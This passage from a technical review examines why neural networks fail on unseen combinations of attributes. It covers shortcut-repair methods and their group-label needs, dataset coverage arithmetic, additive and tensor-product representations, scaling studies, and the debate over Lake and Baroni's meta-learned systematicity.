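A repair can target the wrong cue if the group labels are wrong. Delzer and Bender tried to label groups automatically with Spectral Relevance Analysis, which groups images by the parts that influenced the model. On tissue images where the shortcut was a hospital's colour cast, it picked out a black bar covering part of a few images. On the hair-colour task, it grouped the photographs by background colour instead of gender. They got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets, and often had to draw the groups by hand. On the follicle dataset, RR-ClArC raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 66.7% with correct labels but lowered it to 45.8% with the automatic ones.

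Even when retraining targets the right cue, a model can switch to a second shortcut. In the UrbanCars images, the type of car is linked to both the background and another object in the scene. Balancing only the backgrounds leaves the object as predictive of the label as before. Training on a random 40% of the data, Dharmasiri and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 44.8% when only the background was a shortcut, 52.0% when only the object was, and 16.8% when both were. Some of that drop is expected because two shortcuts create more groups, and the lowest score tends to fall as the number of groups grows. Balancing the groups as far as possible raised the 16.8% to 50.4%, but this required labels for both shortcuts. BERT may have made a similar switch, from word overlap to passives, after its extra training.

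Some methods still need group labels for choosing settings or deciding when to stop training. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) therefore classes both JTT and DFR as methods supervised by validation group labels. MAT can infer these labels, and it did so on Waterbirds without losing accuracy. But on a dataset of online comments, its worst-group accuracy fell from 74.0% with true labels for selection to 68.1% with inferred ones. True labels don't help much either if there are too few of them. With two validation images in a minority group, the group's accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. On the hair-colour task, this led Delzer and Bender in one case to apply P-ClArC at the first layer, although the sixth would have given the best test result.

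Finally, reweighting can't help if the training data contains no images of the combination. Group DRO and DFR both need examples from every group. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) trained Group DRO on Waterbirds with and without the two minority groups. Without them, its two accuracy scores fell from 82.2% and 94.8% to 27.6% and 65.3%. The lower score in each pair is presumably the worst group's.

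CFKD can still work in this situation because it generates the missing images. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) instead pre-trains image-text matching models to make their representations depend less on the background. This kept worst-group accuracy above 90% even when every training bird stood on its usual background. The method also beat a control trained on the same amount of correctly labeled data, so the extra images alone don't explain the result.

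## Whether more varied data and larger models remove the failure

Someone who doesn't know which combinations are missing from a training set can't add them individually, but might hope that scaling up would solve the problem. Scaling up can mean adding training examples, adding distinct combinations, or using a larger model, and these have different effects. For instance, Lippl and Stachenfeld's formula for the memorization leak depends on how many symbols occur in every pairing, so repeating the same pairs doesn't change its result.

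### Counting combinations

If an image has $C$ attributes with $V$ possible values each, there are $V^C$ combinations. Each added attribute multiplies the total by $V$, so a collection of fixed size covers a rapidly shrinking share of them. The table assumes 10 values per attribute.

| Attributes | Possible combinations | Share covered by 1,000 combinations | Combinations needed to cover 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
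| 2 | 100 | 100% | 30 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 100% | 300 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 10% | 3,000 |
| 6 | 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 300,000 |
| 8 | 100,000,000 | 0.001% | 30,000,000 |

Even very large datasets lack many combinations of familiar parts. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tabulated which adjectives appear with which nouns in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images. Most cells in the table were empty, and pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" rarely or never occurred.

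Covering every pair of values takes far fewer images than covering every full combination. Six attributes with 10 values each have 1,500 pairs of values. In a collection of 1,000 images with every value chosen at random, each pair would appear about 10 times and probably none would be missing, but about 37% of the 20,000 possible triples would be. A collection of that size is therefore enough to show every colour with every shape and every shape with every background, but not all six attributes in every arrangement. Whether pairs are enough depends on what the network learns from them and whether the right answer is ever determined by three or more attributes together. The calculation also assumes that the collector controls the values, as with rendered images, whereas photographs from the field mostly repeat the common combinations.

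### More examples or more combinations

In *Attribute Diversity Determines the Systematicity Gap in VQA*, Berlot-Attwell, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) tested the effects of the number of examples and the number of combinations separately. Their dataset, CLEVR-HOPE, contains questions about rendered blocks in two sizes, eight colours, two materials and three shapes. For each of 29 pairs of values, such as "rubber cylinder", they built a training set of 560,000 images with questions and removed the pair from both the images and the text. The systematicity gap is the difference in accuracy between questions about the held-out pair and questions that involve only familiar pairs.

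More training examples generally raised accuracy on the held-out pairs but did not close the gap. For LXMERT, a transformer that processes an image and a question together, the gap levelled off at an average of 5–6 points, though it varied widely between attributes. It levelled off at 7–14 points for attributes with few combinations, such as material and shape, which have only six. For attributes with at least 16 combinations, such as size and colour, it was usually close to zero.

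Colours might be easier to combine than materials. To check this, the researchers used only colours and shapes and varied the number of combinations from 4 to 24. The gap was again larger with fewer combinations. But neither comparison separates the effect of the number of combinations from that of the share the model sees in training. Holding out one combination of four leaves 75%, while holding out one of 24 leaves 96%. If the missing pair is "large rubber", every large block in training is metal, which links size to material far more strongly than a missing cyan cylinder links colour to shape. Some of the gap may also come from the questions, because those about a held-out pair always name both of its values, while other questions need not.

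Uselis and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks to name two attributes of an object, such as a digit and its colour. When each attribute had three values and each value was paired with only one value of the other attribute, accuracy on new combinations was still 60–80 points below accuracy on familiar ones after the number of images was quadrupled. Each digit appeared in only one colour, so more images of the same kind couldn't teach a network to tell digit from colour. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) makes the same argument about linear networks that learn relations between items. Further training on the same facts can't determine a relation that those facts leave open, but adding one new fact can determine it and make several inferences possible at once.

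The experiments with two partners per value are better evidence, because colour alone no longer determines the digit. The networks still classified familiar combinations almost perfectly, but on new ones their accuracy on the digit fell by about 78 points to roughly 22%, below the 33% expected from guessing. This is probably because the networks used colour to narrow down the digit. Each colour appeared with two of the three digits in training, so this strategy rules out the correct digit on a new combination.

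Accuracy on new combinations improved when the researchers added more values, and also when they paired each value with more partners. They then compared this accuracy with the structure of the networks' internal representations.

| Share of combinations in training | Internal representation | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|
| up to 10% | attributes hard to read out | about the same as guessing |
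| 25–75% | attributes readable, partly additive | 60–80% |
| above 75% | strongly additive | above 90% on most datasets |

In an additive representation, the vector for a red square is a vector for "red" plus a vector for "square". Suppose a red square is at $(3,1)$, a blue square at $(1,1)$ and a red circle at $(3,4)$. A blue circle then has to be at $(1,4)$, so a classifier that tells colours apart by the first number and shapes by the second will recognize it without having seen one. Without this structure, a classifier trained on all the combinations can still identify an attribute by working around their irregular positions, but a classifier can't do this for a combination missing from its training data.

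Uselis and colleagues prove that if a representation is perfectly additive and its vectors are suitably independent, seeing each value with two partners is enough to generalize to the remaining combinations. For 10 colours and 10 shapes, that is 20 of the 100 combinations. But their networks became strongly additive only after training on most of the combinations, so the theorem is more useful for a network that has already acquired this structure during pretraining. When they tried this with CLIP and DINOv2, an image model trained without captions, accuracy exceeded 90% on some attributes, but no model was perfect on all of them. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that, under standard training, a model can't generalize to all new combinations without such a structure. They found it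 only partly present in the pretrained models they examined.

In text, more data has helped more steadily. *-CFQ* reports that larger training sets kept reducing errors on new combinations, although the task remained difficult at every size. A program generates the dataset's questions from rules, so a larger set probably also contains more distinct combinations.

### The share of combinations and their number

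The share of combinations a network must see in training depends on how many combinations there are. This matters because seeing 75% of them would be infeasible with more than a few attributes. *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025) trained robots on a third of the possible commands, each made of a verb, an adjective and a noun. Robots that learned 60 of 180 commands succeeded at 85.1% of the ones they hadn't learned, while robots that learned 16 of 48 succeeded at 29%.

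In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) measured the required share for binding attributes to the right objects. They trained pairs of transformers on the same principle as CLIP, one encoding scenes of up to two objects and the other encoding descriptions. The scenes were lists of symbols instead of images, which made the individual attributes easy to recognize. Every object in the test scenes had a combination of attributes that was absent from training, and the model had to rank the correct objects above versions with swapped attributes.

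With 400 possible objects, the models became accurate after seeing about 50% of them. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. In the largest experiment, with 125,000 possible objects, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as coverage rose from 30% to 40%.

Although the required percentage falls, the number of objects needed rises, from 200 of 400 (50%) to 750 of 2,500 (30%) and then 37,500 of 125,000 (30%). Between the last two cases the percentage hardly changed, so the number of objects needed grew about as fast as the number of possible objects. If the threshold stayed at 30% for six attributes with 10 values each, the dataset would need 300,000 of the 1 million possible combinations.

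### Larger models

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scale leads to compositional generalization*, found a more favourable effect of scale. They later changed the title to the more cautious "Scaling can lead to compositional generalization". Each of their tasks is defined by a small network, made by adding together a few sets of weights, called modules, from a fixed stock. A standard feedforward network receives an input and a description of the task, and must produce the small network's output. It is then tested on new combinations of modules.

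The number of training tasks needed for accurate answers on new ones grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. With enough training tasks, larger networks also did better on new tasks, even though they can memorize more tasks individually.

Redhardt and colleagues explain it by comparing the size of a network that memorizes every selection of modules with the size of one that learns the rule. They prove that a network can reproduce all the tasks to a given precision with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules. Going from 16 to 32 modules would double the neurons, while the possible selections of three modules would rise from 560 to 4,960. A network that memorized every selection would therefore soon need to be much larger than one that had learned the rule. The proof does not show that training will find the smaller solution.

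These findings are consistent with those on images, because Redhardt and colleagues scaled their data by adding distinct tasks, not more examples of the same ones. They are harder to reconcile with Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger reweighted models did worse on rare groups. The results probably differ because Sagawa and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset with a shortcut and a few exceptions, which a large network could easily memorize, whereas Redhardt and colleagues planted no shortcut and drew fresh inputs throughout training. Larger models may therefore do better once the data support the general rule, but worse when a shortcut with a few memorized exceptions fits the data just as well.

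Making pretrained language models larger also had mixed results. *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023) describes a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues that used a task that turns sentences into formal representations. After fine-tuning on this task, larger models did no better, or did worse, on new combinations. When models received examples in the prompt instead, larger ones did better, but smaller fine-tuned models still beat them. These results may no longer apply because current models are so different.

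### When the data and the model guarantee success

Some training sets are not enough to learn a rule from, however large they are. Redhardt and colleagues identify two requirements: every part must occur in training, and no group of parts may occur only with one another. The addition task shows why the second requirement matters. Suppose that A and B only appear with C and D, while E and F only appear with G and H. A model could add 1 to its values for A and B and subtract 1 from its values for C and D without changing any training answer, but its answer for A + G would be off by 1. A single training pair that linked the two groups, such as A + H, would expose the error. In the researchers' experiments, breaking either requirement harmed generalization. Making some parts very rare also harmed it, but making some very common did not.

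Even good coverage doesn't force an ordinary network to learn the rule, since the network can fit the same data by memorizing combinations. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model will be right on every new combination if it combines the parts by the same function as the process that generated the data and fits the training distribution perfectly. The training data must also contain every part and enough information to work out what each part contributes.

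For addition, such a model has one number per symbol and no way of storing a pair. Once it fits (3, 0), (0, 4) and (0, 0), its answer to 3 + 4 has to be

$$f(3,0) + f(0,4) - f(0,0) = 3 + 4 - 0 = 7.$$

The kernel model with a conjunction salience of 0.2 fitted the same three pairs but answered 4.67, because it could assign part of each sum to the pair itself.

The amount of data needed depends on how the parts combine. In an example by Wiedemer and colleagues, small figures cover one another in an image. If they sit at similar positions in every training image, the figure in front always hides much of the one behind it, and no model could reconstruct the hidden figure.

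Two other papers from 2023 give similar guarantees for networks that generate images. In *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning*, the network generates a separate image of each object and adds the images together. If it identifies the objects correctly, it also generates new combinations of them correctly. *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation* studies a somewhat wider class of such networks.

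These guarantees require the designer to know how the parts combine. A network that adds images together can't handle one object partly hiding another, because the hidden part should disappear instead of being added. A model that outputs one number per symbol and adds them can't multiply or learn transitive equivalence. A more flexible way of combining parts would cover more tasks, but it would also allow more wrong rules, which the training data would then have to rule out.

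### Learning from many small languages

A designer can train a network to look for a rule, without fixing the rule in advance, by giving it many tasks that each require new combinations. In 2023, Lake and Baroni, who had introduced the SCAN commands, did this with thousands of small artificial languages. Each training episode has its own hidden grammar, which translates made-up words into sequences of colours. One word might mean "repeat the previous colour three times". A standard transformer is given some translated phrases and has to translate new ones. Earlier episodes provide evidence that words generally combine with one another, whereas nothing in SCAN's training data showed that "jump" could combine with "twice".

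Lake and Baroni reported that the network generalized at least as systematically as people did. They presented this as an answer to Fodor and Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that neural networks lack the structured representations that human thought requires.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, dispute the claim. They ignored which made-up word stood for which colour or operation and compared only the operations in each grammar. By this measure, 179 of the 200 validation episodes used a combination of operations that also appeared in the 100,000 training episodes. The network could have memorized these combinations and used the examples only to work out what each word stood for.

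They also reran the trained network 10 times on each test query and found episodes in which it answered only 41%, 52% and 54% of the queries correctly. In the worst one, it confused the word for "twice" with the word for "thrice". The only example that contained "twice" also contained "thrice", but several others showed clearly what "thrice" meant.

The overlap is a serious weakness of the test, since success on 90% of the episodes could come from either a general ability or memorized patterns. It doesn't prove that the network relied on memorized patterns, which would require comparing its accuracy on those 179 episodes with its accuracy on the other 21. The low scores come from the three worst episodes, so they show that the network is sometimes inconsistent but are little guide to how often. Woydt and colleagues tested only this one network, which isn't enough to support their claim that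 neural networks in general haven't achieved systematic compositional abilities.

Both sides agree that Lake and Baroni's network could handle new problems similar to those in its training, but not completely new kinds. *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024) reports that Lake and Baroni reached this conclusion themselves. Training on many tasks therefore raises again the question of whether the training covers enough combinations, now of operations instead of words.

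### Compositional representations without generalization

If a network represents a sentence or a scene by its parts, one might expect it to handle new combinations of those parts. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, looked for such representations in small networks and in seven large language models. They treated each input as a set of fillers in roles. In "cats chase dogs", "cats" fills the role of subject and "dogs" the role of object. Their method approximates the network's internal vector by

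$$W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ is a vector for a filler, $r_i$ is a vector for its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one by every number in the other. $W$ and $b$ then adjust the result to the network's own coordinates. Replacing the network's vectors with these approximations changed its behaviour very little.

To test whether the networks just stored each pair of filler and role separately, the researchers left some pairs out when they fitted the formula. In almost all cases (arithmetic in the language model GPT-OSS was an exception), the formula still predicted the network's vectors for the missing pairs better than the best possible guesses did. This is good evidence that the networks build these vectors in a regular way. But the networks themselves had been trained on the pairs that were left out of the formula's fitting. The failures that McCoy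 and colleagues discuss come from earlier studies of other networks.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that a network might develop regular representations only for the combinations it has encountered. Word2vec, a 2013 model that stores one vector per word, shows how this could happen. Subtracting its vector for "man" from its vector for "king" and adding its vector for "woman" reportedly gives a result close to its vector for "queen". If "queen" had never occurred in training, training could not have moved its vector to the right place, however regular the other vectors were. They leave open whether this also explains failures in more complex networks.

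In the binding study by Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh, CLIP's vector for a scene with two objects was close to the sum of two object vectors, and subtracting one object's vector and adding another's gave a vector that behaved like the edited scene. The researchers then trained separate networks to predict CLIP's vectors from lists of the objects' attributes. On scenes with objects left out of this training, the predicted vectors usually revealed the right colours and shapes, but for the image encoder they identified the right objects at most 20% of the time. The object vectors themselves therefore don't seem to follow a simple rule that applies to every colour and shape, which could explain why CLIP's image and text encoders disagree about unfamiliar objects.

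Adding up attributes can't solve this problem. If red is 1, blue is 2, a cube is 1 and a sphere is 3, then a red cube and a blue sphere add up to 7, and so do a blue cube and a red sphere. Multiplying within each object before adding gives $1\times1 + 2\times3 = 7$ for the first scene and $2\times1 + 1\times3 = 5$ for the second. The transformers that learned to bind new objects had representations that fitted a formula with such products. An additive representation may therefore be enough for one object with two attributes but not for a scene with several objects.

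Redhardt and colleagues measured representations on combinations that were new to the network itself. When their networks generalized, a linear decoder could recover from the hidden layers which modules a new task used. Networks that failed lost this information in the deeper layers, even when the input included it explicitly. The researchers found a similar relationship in four image generators, using prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes and a Hawaiian shirt. The generators succeeded more often on types of prompt whose parts a decoder could recover more accurately. Decoding accuracy accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success, depending on the generator. This doesn't establish that better representations caused the successes, because some types of prompt could be harder both to decode and to draw.
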